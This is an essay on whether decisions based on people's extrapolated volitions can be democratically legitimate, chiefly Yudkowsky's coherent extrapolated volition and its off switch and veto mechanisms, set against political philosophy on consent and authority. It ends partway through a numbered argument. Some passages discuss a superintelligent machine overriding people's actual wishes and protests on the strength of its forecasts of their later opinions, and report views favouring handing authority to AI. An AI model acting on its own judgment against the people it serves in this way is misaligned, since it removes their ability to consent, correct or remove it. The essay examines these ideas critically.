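# The democratic legitimacy of decisions made for people by their extrapolated selves

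## Extrapolated populations, votes and legitimacy

An extrapolated volition is what a person would want after certain stated improvements, such as knowing more or thinking for longer. Several writers have proposed that societies make some collective decisions by working out and combining their members' extrapolated volitions instead of counting their votes. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a future superintelligent machine acting on behalf of all humankind. In more modest versions, a statistician estimates how an electorate would have voted with better information, or a randomly selected group of citizens studies a question and answers it for everyone else.

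A decision made for people by their extrapolated selves may be wiser than the one they would have made themselves, but it may also be one they would have voted down. Political philosophers have long asked what gives anyone the right to make decisions that bind others. In a democracy, the usual answer is that the people took part in an election. Defenders of an extrapolated decision cannot give that answer, and the dispute is over whether they have another and whether it is as good.

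### Decision and volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, while his volition is for box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who simply hands him box A will leave him disappointed.

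Yudkowsky's options for a helper who knows where the diamond is include advising Fred to ask for B, opening both boxes so that he can look, handing him B regardless, secretly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Most of these get Fred his diamond, but they differ in who decides. Fred makes an informed choice if the helper opens the boxes, but a helper who hands him B against his request has chosen for him, based on a claim about what he would have said.

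Extrapolating someone's volition means modelling the person, applying the improvements that make up the idealisation, and finding out what the resulting counterpart wants. In Fred's case the idealisation is a single fact, but it can go much further. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, a reference entry on a discussion site about rationality, adds more time to consider arguments, better self-knowledge and more self-control. Someone set on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop on seeing how much bitterness lay behind the campaign. The entry also warns that some things change a mind without giving it any reason to change, so whoever designs an idealisation has to say which changes count as improvements. The ideal-adviser theories of John Harsanyi and Peter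 Railton are among the idea's close relatives in academic philosophy. They tie what is good for a person to the wishes of a better-informed version of that person.

Yudkowsky also imagines a harder case than Fred's diamond, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what computer code this Fred would want a benevolent machine to run. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who finally did. Yudkowsky calls this gap *distance*, meaning how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also defines *spread*, which is how unpredictable the extrapolated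 self's wishes are, and *muddle*, which is self-contradiction, as with a man who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one.

Yudkowsky thinks humans should not extrapolate each other's volitions beyond a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. His reasons are that people extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. He does not apply the same limit to a vastly more capable machine. Both reasons concern the extrapolator's skill and motives, so they do not apply to an extrapolator that is accurate and well-meaning. Any remaining objection to such an extrapolator would concern the right to decide.

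An extrapolated population is the set of counterparts whose wishes go into a decision, each an improved version of a real person. An extrapolated vote is the choice that someone attributes to one of these counterparts, not a vote the real person has cast. The counterparts' wishes determine a decision only once the designer has chosen a rule for combining them, such as a simple majority.

### The right to decide

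Legitimacy has a descriptive and a normative sense. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive one, in which a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its right to rule, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in the law. Surveys can measure this perceived legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is a decision-maker's moral right to make and enforce a decision, and people's belief in that right does not establish it. Some theorists separate the two senses less sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* cites David Beetham, who holds that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. By Beetham's test, a decision made by people's extrapolated selves would be legitimate only if the public's own beliefs could justify making decisions that way.

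A legitimate decision need not be a good one. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) imagines a tax law that charges him more than is just. A properly working democracy passed the law after open debate, in which his objections were heard but not adequately answered. He argues that, within limits, the law still binds him. Philosophers disagree about how far legitimacy and justice can diverge. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate without being just, but that just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit holds that either can exist without the other. On his account, a state is just if the social order it imposes protects its citizens from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. Pettit's view shows the problem for extrapolation most clearly, because it implies that a benevolent machine could impose exactly the right laws and still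 lack the legitimacy to impose them.

A right to coerce is distinct from a duty to obey. Estlund uses *legitimacy* for the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing commands, where the permission comes from the process that produced them, and *authority* for the moral power to make an action required or forbidden by command. Jason Brennan, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense*, argues that either can exist without the other. Legitimacy might permit a government to tax people, but it would take authority to make their refusal wrong. Similarly, a boxer may punch his opponent, but the opponent may still dodge. A council could also have authority without legitimacy, if everyone had a duty to obey it but it was never permitted to use force.

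Applbaum (2010), in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, defends the related possibility that a legitimate power can change people's moral situation without necessarily putting them under a duty to obey. This leaves room for civil disobedience against a law that is legitimate but unjust. Other writers think legitimacy requires more. The fullest of the three concepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) is a "right to rule", which combines justified enforcement with the power to impose duties and a claim on others to respect that rule.

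Extrapolated decisions are easier to defend if enforcement and obedience are treated separately, because a defender of their normative legitimacy then has to show only that someone may enforce them, not that people have a duty to obey them. According to Brennan, most philosophers who write on the subject doubt that people have a duty to obey any existing government.

### One hundred voters

Suppose 100 people vote on a measure. Blocs X and Z vote for it, bloc Y votes against, and it passes. But the members of Z have a relevant fact wrong, as Fred did. If everyone knew the facts, Z would switch sides, while X and Y would vote as before.

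| Bloc | Members | Vote cast | Extrapolated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | For | For |
| Z | 25 | For | Against |
| Y | 35 | Against | Against |
| Result | 100 | Passes, 65 to 35 | Fails, 40 to 60 |

Anyone who judges political procedures purely by their results will tend to favour the extrapolated count, because the counterparts know everything the real voters know and something more. Joseph Raz's account of authority also supports it, at least for Z. On Raz's view, one party normally has authority over another when the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to it by following the first party's directives than by relying on its own judgement. Z's members are about to get something they would reject if they understood it, so they might well do better by deferring. This argument is harder to make to X, whose members won the actual vote and either knew what they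 were voting for or would have voted the same way if they had. The extrapolated count turns their win into a loss because of how somebody has counted Z.

The extrapolated result could also be wrong, because an informed majority can still be unjust. X and Y disagree even when both know all the facts, so they presumably disagree about values.

Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known statistical defence of majority decisions, does not support the actual vote. The theorem assumes two options, one of them correct, and voters who judge independently. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is even more likely to be right, and its reliability grows with the number of voters. With 101 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 16 per cent. Z's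 members share a single misconception, so their judgements are hardly independent, and adding voters with the same misconception would enlarge the majority without making it more reliable.

The actual vote's advantage is its procedure. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair democratic process makes its outcome legitimate, whatever it is, and some add that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a similar case against replacing elections with AI. It argues that voters determine for themselves how their preferences enter the count, whereas a machine that infers preferences from language gives them weights that nobody can easily interpret.

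Estlund argues that fairness alone is too thin a basis for legitimacy. A coin flip is fair in that everyone has the same zero chance of changing the outcome, but nobody thinks it could justify a law as well as an election does. He concludes that a procedure's tendency to reach correct decisions must also count. This seems to favor extrapolation, which promises to be correct more often, but Estlund also argues that knowing what should be done does not by itself entitle someone to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, because it came from a process that is better than random and that people of every reasonable outlook could accept. X's members could reasonably doubt that anyone has extrapolated Z correctly. This objection would weaken if they could check the extrapolation themselves,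 so Estlund's argument does not permanently rule out extrapolated votes.

Brennan rejects the jury comparison, arguing that a jailer who knows a prisoner is innocent may release him simply because the verdict is wrong, without claiming authority over anyone. An official who knew of Z's mistake might refuse to carry out the measure for the same reason. But refusing to enforce one decision is a smaller step than enforcing another, and this example favours extrapolation because the extrapolated result changes nothing. If instead 65 people voted a measure down and their counterparts would pass it, following the extrapolated result would mean imposing a law that most voters had just rejected.

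As the example stands, the vote of 65 to 35 has the better claim to legitimacy. Real people cast those votes, by a method that they could all see and that treated them alike. In the extrapolated result, 25 of the 60 votes against the measure, enough to decide the outcome, exist only in someone's calculation. That calculation is a strong reason to tell Z the facts and vote again, which is the equivalent of opening Fred's boxes. If the calculation is accurate, the second vote will defeat the measure with real ballots, and if it is not, everyone will see the error.

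Sometimes a second vote is impossible because there is no time, the explanation would take years, or Z refuses to listen. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act.

One question is whether a vote that nobody cast can authorise a decision. Kant and Rawls both tied legitimacy to what people would accept under suitable conditions. A. John Simmons replies that hypothetical agreement can show at most that an institution is morally defensible, and that only actual consent gives it a right to rule particular people.

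The other question is whether it matters that no living population endorses the result. Yudkowsky concedes that the output of his proposal may not match "even the best vote of any real, actual adult humankind", since the machine would look for something good enough across a range of possible extrapolations. Functionalists about the state could accept this, because they hold that some ends, such as security or basic justice, are urgent enough to justify rule without the consent of the ruled. Anna Stilz argues that political institutions must also reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them, although she lets a state override those who reject the requirements of basic justice. It is not clear that the judgements of people's improved counterparts would meet her requirement, since they may not count as the people's own.

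Both questions call for argument, and surveys cannot settle them, because people may accept a decision that nobody had the right to make. Data can show how often the problem arises, which depends on how many voters in real electorates would switch sides if they were better informed. To reverse a vote of 65 to 35, at least 16 of the 100 voters have to switch. If Z had been only 10, better information would have narrowed the margin without changing the result, and the two procedures would have agreed.

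*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) found that participants were willing to abide by outcomes less because they agreed with them than because the decisions felt justified and transparent. Many who saw no display of the votes described the system as a "black box". For those who did see one, it was the main reason they considered the result legitimate. Extrapolated populations lack this source of legitimacy because they have no ballots to display.

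## How coherent extrapolated volition would decide for humankind

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends to everyone alive the question a helper might ask about Fred and his two boxes. Yudkowsky proposed it as part of a larger engineering plan. Even if a team knew how to give a superintelligent machine a goal that stayed stable while the machine rewrote its own code, the team would still have to choose the goal. Yudkowsky did not trust any team, including his own, to write a list of moral principles, because later generations would probably find some of the principles horrifying and could no longer change them. He wanted the machine to act where people's extrapolated volitions agreed.

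### Four improvements

The idealisation begins with what people would want if they *knew more*, as in the case of Fred and the diamond. *Thought faster* covers people who have the facts but have not worked out what follows from them. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see, after another week's thought, how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to mean thinking more intelligently.

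The third improvement, *were more the people we wished we were*, changes motives. Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts other people. A machine that could inspect Fred's mind would find that his real reason is hatred of Steve, that he also believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred one day. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This goes well beyond telling Fred which box holds the diamond, because the machine overrides his firm decision by applying a standard that he holds but does not live up to.

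Finally, the machine works out what people would want if they *had grown up farther together*. It has to model people arguing with and influencing one another, including the social pressures that make them kinder, because Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell. It may leave out influences that people would not think worth including, such as trash-talk television. An extrapolated vote under CEV is therefore not the vote a person would reach by private study, since a counterpart may change her mind because of a conversation with another counterpart, in a history nobody has lived through.

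People's wishes also govern the method itself. A desire counts towards Fred's volition only if Fred would want it to count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated volitions favour that. But because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," as Yudkowsky writes, somebody has to write the procedure that the machine runs first, and it must already work well enough to determine which procedure people would prefer.

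### From wishes to actions

Spread, muddle and distance are all reasons to give a wish less weight. If a machine can predict only a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, it has little reason to fetch one. Yudkowsky uses *coherence* to mean strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable, with no strong opposition. Coherence increases as more people support something and as they support it more strongly, whether from emotion or from settled philosophy. Opposition reduces coherence, and more so as more people oppose the thing, but muddled opposition reduces it less.

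A weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humankind might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if each person's preference counted in proportion to its strength, the 10 per cent would prevail once each of them cared more than six times as much as each person in the 60 per cent. The extrapolated count among the hundred voters described earlier was 60 to 40 against the measure, but by the same arithmetic bloc X's 40 members could still carry it if each cared more than one and a half times as much as each opponent.

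In practice they would need more than that, because Yudkowsky's machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and needs the most agreement to steer humankind into one narrowly specified future. He imagines that people's very distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. He thinks this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic to read, the machine should leave the matter pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

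These rules would make CEV cautious, but Yudkowsky weakened them later in the same essay. He realized he had confused the initial procedure with a sketch of a world he would like to live in, and he moved the rules about coherence into the sketch. He reasoned that an initial procedure that demanded compromise on everything could never get rid of that demand, and that a strong enough win should be enough to rewrite the procedure outright. The lower bar for prevention might therefore not apply when the machine makes its most far-reaching choice, the choice of what should replace the original procedure.

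Yudkowsky is inconsistent about whether extrapolated volitions vote. In defining coherence, he writes that it "is not a simple question of a majority vote." Yet he later says that it would take a majority vote of extrapolated volitions to decide how to judge wisdom and kindness, and that the majority would choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. One way to reconcile the passages is to read him as saying that coherence decides ordinary outcomes and majority votes decide changes to the rules. That fits his wish for a world that requires compromise over rules "but not meta-rules".

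He never sets out such a division, though, and his answer to the essay's last question leaves open whether the calculation would produce anything like individual votes. The machine might estimate the total directly, as a pollster does. In his example, it could be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on some proposition. He would like the sense of participation that comes from knowing his own choices had played some part, but he guesses that CEV could work without it.

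### A result that no humankind would choose

In the same answer, Yudkowsky concedes that CEV may not match the vote of any adult humankind, meaning one that has finished growing up in some particular way. Nobody can predict which way that would be, so the machine would choose a solution that is good enough across the possibilities, which he calls satisficing as opposed to maximising. He guesses that people would prefer this because it would limit the machine to "emergency first aid" and leave humankind to decide its own future.

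The mismatch can arise in a small invented case. Suppose humankind could grow up in two equally likely ways, and the machine must choose now between options A, B and S. Within each future, everyone agrees on each option's score, from 0 to 10.

| Option | Score in Future 1 | Score in Future 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| S | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If any score of 5 or more is acceptable, only S is acceptable in both futures, so a satisficing machine picks it. But everyone in Future 1 would vote for A over S, and everyone in Future 2 would vote for B over S. The machine therefore chooses an option that both populations would reject, even though it has modelled them perfectly.

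Satisficing is not the whole cause. At even odds, a machine that maximised the average score would also pick S, which averages 6, over A and B, which each average 5. The problem arises because the machine must act before it can determine which humankind it is acting for. Satisficing makes the problem worse when the odds are uneven. If Future 1 has probability *p*, option A averages 10*p* and option B averages 10(1 − *p*), so a maximiser prefers S only while *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. At *p* = 0.9 it would choose A, which averages 9. A machine that required an acceptable result in both futures would still choose S, with a 90% chance of denying a unanimous humankind its favourite option in order to guard against the less likely future.

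The unanimous rejection of S does not prove that S was a bad choice, just as people who wish they had kept the money they spent on insurance were not necessarily foolish to buy it. But CEV's defenders do lose their most natural argument. They cannot tell the people of Future 1 that the machine gave them what they would have voted for if they had been wiser, because they would have voted for A. They can say only that S was tolerable to everyone these people might have become. That makes the choice prudent, but it does not give the machine a right to rule.

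Where humankind's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the machine to keep options open and wait for people to decide. If waiting does little harm, the people of Future 1 can reach their future and vote for A themselves. The conflict remains for decisions that cannot wait, and an emergency measure that everyone could live with is easier to defend in those cases.

### Majorities, rights and the off switch

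Yudkowsky raises the objection that CEV risks "a tyranny of the extrapolated majority", and asks why the machine should not instead follow each person's own extrapolated volition for that person. He replies that a collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, but nobody could turn an individual procedure back into a collective one, so any mistake in it would be permanent. He adds that the extrapolated wishes of infants and people with Alzheimer's disease might not include the kind of rescue that the other 95 per cent of humankind would want for them.

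The objection is hardest to answer in a case that Yudkowsky himself describes, in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to be kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he understands it.

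One questioner found this disturbing and asked why certain rights should not hold whatever the majority thinks. Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He argues that the machine can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them, and that a programmer who built in his own list would be taking over the world. He adds that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expects the extrapolated volitions to adopt a bill of rights for themselves, and the majority to say afterwards that he should never have put those rights to a vote.

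This is a good argument against rights that nobody can revise, but a much weaker one against the entrenched rights in many constitutions, which only a large majority can remove. A right that 90 per cent of extrapolated volitions could repeal would protect the 20 per cent in his example and still allow people to correct a mistaken list. Yudkowsky might object that this brings back the inertia he wanted to avoid. But leaving rights out is also a choice with winners and losers, and he accepts the general point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

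Yudkowsky's main safeguard is an off switch. Before the machine acts, one person, whom he calls the Last Judge, looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The Last Judge cannot amend the outcome. Yudkowsky suggests choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded, although he leaves open whether a finished theory would require a Last Judge. After a stop, the programmers could try another version, but he would allow them only about three attempts in all, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He considers it gerrymandering to go through solutions until they find one they like.

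The Last Judge in effect casts the only vote in a referendum on the future of humankind. The obvious democratic alternative is to show everyone the outcome and let them all vote. Yudkowsky does not discuss that option, but his doubts about letting anyone see the outcome suggest an objection to it. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and they might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. He thinks that something in humankind's future is guaranteed to horrify people today, however good that future is. Voters in a world referendum might therefore reject an outcome because its improvements horrified them.

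The Last Judge, however, is also a person of today. If the horror people today feel at an outcome is such poor evidence against it, the Judge's veto deserves little more trust than a veto by the public. Defenders of the Judge have to argue that a carefully chosen individual can tell moral progress from disaster better than most people can. This may be true, but Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies to the Judge as much as to any other expert.

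### Power without authority

Asked what happens if a person disagrees with the result, Yudkowsky replies that "A CEV has no moral authority", his most direct statement about the right to decide. He says nobody has to change their opinions to match it, and he intends to keep making his own decisions so that he can one day "grow up and vote". He does not want the machine to argue with people or even display its reasoning. He fears that people would stop working out their own philosophies if they could consult their own volitions.

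He also presents CEV as only a first step, meant to find out what arrangement people want. The extrapolated volitions might choose a legislature, a constitution, a different machine or no machine. He expects CEV to turn into direct voting over time. His only objection to direct voting now is that people's decisions differ from their volitions. Those decisions already carry some weight in the extrapolation, and as people learned more and grew wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions, until their votes decided the outcome.

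Estlund distinguishes authority, the power to create duties, from legitimacy, the permission to enforce. Yudkowsky presents CEV as a temporary process and claims no authority for it, which leaves open whether it would be legitimate. Giving up authority would be a sacrifice for a government, because its subjects could then disobey with a clear conscience. But CEV might change the background conditions of life, such as the fact that people grow old and weak, and nobody can disobey a change like that. Whether people have a duty to comply therefore makes no practical difference, and the question that matters is whether anyone may switch CEV on.

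Making CEV temporary does not remove the problem either. Emergency governments are temporary too, and people rightly ask who appointed them and who can dismiss them. Under CEV, the date of the handover to direct voting would depend on how well people's decisions matched their volitions, as measured by the machine's own extrapolation. The citizens who took over would also have grown up under conditions that CEV had helped choose. Yudkowsky promises that "If we scream, the rules change", but he also lets a future self's predicted horror outweigh a present decision. The machine could therefore overrule people who protested against it, based on its forecast of their later opinions.

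His comparison with first aid is more persuasive. A paramedic may treat an unconscious stranger without consent if the treatment is urgent and goes no further than necessary. A machine that only prevented an imminent extinction, with no time to ask anybody, would be in a similar position. But humankind is conscious, and people can wait and vote on less urgent questions, such as ageing or the status of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky hopes that CEV would confine itself to emergencies, but the starting procedure does not require this, since the extrapolated volitions may choose anything.

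Yudkowsky could still reply that someone has to choose the machine's goal: "Either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do." He insists that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. This is a strong reason to prefer CEV to a goal that its builders pick, but not to one that living people have debated and approved, since that would also give humanity the power of determination. To defend CEV against a goal approved in this way, he has to rely on his claim that people's decisions are too far from their volitions. That claim may be true, but it concerns the quality of the decision, as did the case for handing Fred box B.

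CEV also differs from elected government in its accountability. Yudkowsky admits that moral responsibility for particular choices within CEV would be hard to trace before direct voting began, because a choice could be made without any human intending it. He says to hold his own institute and its donors responsible for the fact that the machine intervened at all. Voters can remove a government they hold responsible, but they would have no such remedy against the donors once the machine was running.

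### A check by the contributors

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on an explanatory website, lists the improvements as knowledge, consideration of arguments, self-knowledge and self-control, and no longer includes growing up together. It also makes CEV a goal for a project's second advanced AI, after a first one with a more limited task has dealt with the immediate danger. Strength of feeling still counts, so a small group that cared intensely about animals could protect them from a majority with little interest in harming them.

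The Arbital version also has an answer to the selfish majority. It supposes that 90 per cent of people, on any reasonable extrapolation, would want a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. They would want this so much that even a passionate minority could not outweigh them. The proposed remedy gives the people who contributed to the project a veto, in three stages:

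1. The machine extrapolates everyone on Earth, with equal weight.
2. It extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed. Their extrapolated volition accepts or rejects everyone's result as a whole. If it accepts, the machine carries out that result.
3. If it rejects, the machine extrapolates everyone again, but discards any decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' volition then accepts or rejects this fallback. After a second rejection, the AI shuts down safely and the project thinks again.

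Further rules are meant to prevent strategic behaviour. The machine deletes any worry about the veto from the extrapolated population, so that the threat of rejection cannot influence what people want. It also deletes any hope the contributors have of a better result at a later stage, so that they judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow.

This arrangement treats people only partly as equals. Everyone has the same weight in the first extrapolation, but contributors have a further say, and those who contributed more have more of it. The parliamentary equivalent would be an upper house that allotted seats by investment and could veto any law. If the contributors' volition followed a simple weighted majority, one person credited with 51 per cent of the work could block what the extrapolated selves of eight billion people had agreed on.

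The veto gives the contributors limited control over the outcome. The process can end in everyone's result, the fallback or a shutdown, and even a free choice among the three would give them only 1.6 bits of influence, exactly what Yudkowsky allowed the programmers in 2004. That is little in engineering terms, but one bit can decide everything in politics. A king who can only sign or refuse each law is still not his subjects' equal, even though he has just one bit of influence per law.

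The Arbital fallback departs further from the 2004 essay. In that essay, Yudkowsky strongly disliked the suggestion that the machine give more weight to the wise and kind, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He thought that programmers who wrote their own criteria for wisdom and kindness into the machine would be taking over the world by proxy. He did allow that, if CEV failed, a team might start again from an imaginary civilisation of especially nice people. The fallback makes something similar part of the plan, by excluding the uncaring parts of people's extrapolated wills using a test the designers have written.

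Arbital defends the exclusion as poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to act unilaterally cannot complain when others exclude them unilaterally. This may answer the people whose wills the machine discards, but it does not answer a bystander who thinks that nobody should have the power to discard them. The defence of the veto is that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. That is convincing when the veto ends in a shutdown, because refusing to help someone is different from ruling them. But when the veto leads to the fallback, the contributors go on to rule everyone, on the basis of an electorate that only they have approved.

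A reader of the Arbital page made the opposite objection to equal weights. The reader argued that if the aim is to keep people from fighting over the machine, each person should get enough influence to have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator such an incentive, because their influence would shrink enormously. A reply pointed to newly added passages, including the one on selfish majorities that contains the contributors' check.

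Arbital gives two different reasons for weighting everyone equally. The first is that ignoring powerless living people, such as infants and uncontacted tribes, would be unkind, which implies that people are owed equal weight. The second is that counting all living people, and leaving out the dead, is an obvious line on which everyone in current politics could agree. If equal weight rests only on such an agreement, the people able to build the machine can ask for better terms, which might include the veto. Supporters of democracy usually hold that citizens are entitled to an equal vote even when they have no bargaining power.

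### The proposal in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky has since become more doubtful that anyone should attempt CEV. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, he accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining volitions, in which a randomly chosen dictator takes over if negotiations fail. If 1 per cent of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, the others might have to concede the entire future to avoid the risk that one of that 1 per cent would be chosen. Yudkowsky added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to deliberate.

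Yudkowsky's more urgent concern is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue any chosen goal. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods can be expected to end in human extinction, and calls for an aggressive policy response to avert it. If this is right, a project that tried to implement CEV today would fail before the question of its legitimacy arose. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, questions the need for a goal like CEV, because he rejects the view that people must build AIs they would trust as dictators of the universe.

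The wider question of who should decide became a public dispute in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Leaders at Meta and OpenAI opposed such a transfer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

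A handover of that kind need not involve anyone's extrapolated volition. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for itself and for humanity, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo finds it hard to see how most of humanity would have consented to this. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought it an advantage of CEV that humankind would never turn its destiny over to "an external god", even a humane one, because the machine would act on wishes that began in human minds. However, he kept such a god as a fallback in case extrapolation did not work.

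## Whether hypothetical consent can authorise a decision

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Long before Yudkowsky, political philosophers argued that power over people is easier to justify if they would accept it. If hypothetical consent can replace real consent, anyone who enforces an extrapolated vote can answer Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", by saying that the people subject to the decision would have agreed to it.

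### From the general will to the original position

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished citizens' private wishes from the general will, which aims at their common good. When citizens vote on a law, each gives an opinion on whether it accords with the general will. Those who lose learn that they were mistaken about what they willed as citizens, and if they refuse to obey, the others may force them to be free. A person can therefore vote against what he supposedly wills. But Rousseau's citizens discover the general will by assembling and voting. He insisted that nobody could will on their behalf, which a machine would be doing if it calculated the general will from a model of them.

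In an essay of 1793, Immanuel Kant described the original contract as a test for lawmakers, who must ask whether a whole people could agree to a law. A law that reserves privileges for a hereditary class fails, because the people without the privileges could not agree to it. If agreement is possible, subjects must treat the law as just, even if they would probably refuse it when asked. However, the test restrains lawmakers who already hold power on other grounds, and does not give power to someone who merely knows what people could accept.

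John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose for their society from an original position, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own class, talents and convictions so that they cannot rig the principles in their own favour. He thought that a society that kept to these principles would come as close as any society can to being voluntary. Estlund (2017), in *Normative Consent and Authority*, doubts this because the parties to the agreement want only what Rawls stipulates. A real person would need "a thorough make-over" before taking part, and the resulting choice would reveal little about that person's own will.

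Estlund calls this kind of hypothetical consent standard-based, because the answer comes from a standard of reason or morality. The attitude-based kind starts from what a particular person believes and wants. Suppose a musician is in a coma. Surgeons can remove the fingers of his left hand, which would end his career as a saxophonist, or let a disease spread, which would stop him from singing. To work out what he would choose, they have to know how much he cares about playing and singing. Estlund thinks the musician's hypothetical consent may carry moral weight, because he really has these attitudes and would have used them to decide.

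Extrapolated volition starts from a person's actual attitudes, so it has a better claim than the original position to represent real people. Fred's extrapolated volition is for box B only because Fred himself wants the diamond inside it. But the more the idealisation changes Fred's attitudes, the more his idealised counterpart resembles the made-over Joe.

A contract also needs everyone's agreement, which an extrapolated vote seldom provides. Among the hundred voters described earlier, the 40 members of bloc X have not agreed to the extrapolated result even hypothetically. A defender has to claim that they would accept the procedure, including decisions that go against them, which is a bold prediction because they have just won a real vote.

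Isaiah Berlin thought that arguments of this kind had been useful to tyrants. His lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) accepts that it can be right to coerce people for the sake of something, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But the coercer may go further and declare that they are already pursuing it, because each of them has a "real" self that the everyday self may know nothing about, and only the real self's wishes count. A ruler who believes this can bully or torture people on behalf of their real selves and call the result their freedom. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a man "would choose if he were something he is not" with what he actually chooses.

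Berlin objects to pretending that people's wishes have not been overridden. He does not say that overriding them is always wrong. Defenders of extrapolation can avoid his objection by admitting that Z's members voted for the measure and that the extrapolated count goes against their votes. But they can then no longer justify the decision by saying that Z chose it.

### A contract that nobody made

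The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a simpler objection to Rawls. He said a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all," rather than a pale form of a real one (quoted in Stark, 2000, *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*). If someone would have agreed to a rule for good reasons, those reasons may make it fair to enforce the rule against them, but the fact that they would have agreed is not a further reason. Stark gives the example of a man who weeds a garden without asking and then demands $25 from the owner because she would have agreed to that price. Even if she would have, he has no right to collect the money.

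The first of two problems that Enoch (2017) identifies in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* is that hypothetical consent is no substitute for actual consent. Consenting is the use of a power, and a power has its effect only when its owner uses it, just as nobody deserves a medal for a race they would have won had they entered.

The second problem appears when one asks why people would consent. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive, and she would agree to it if she were awake, because she is afraid of death and cares about her family and her work. These already seem to be sufficient reasons to give her the blood. Enoch turns the point into what he calls the Transitivity Argument, which applies equally to the permission to treat a patient and to the legitimacy of a state:

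1. The action or institution is justified because people would consent to it.
2. They would consent to it because of certain underlying reasons.
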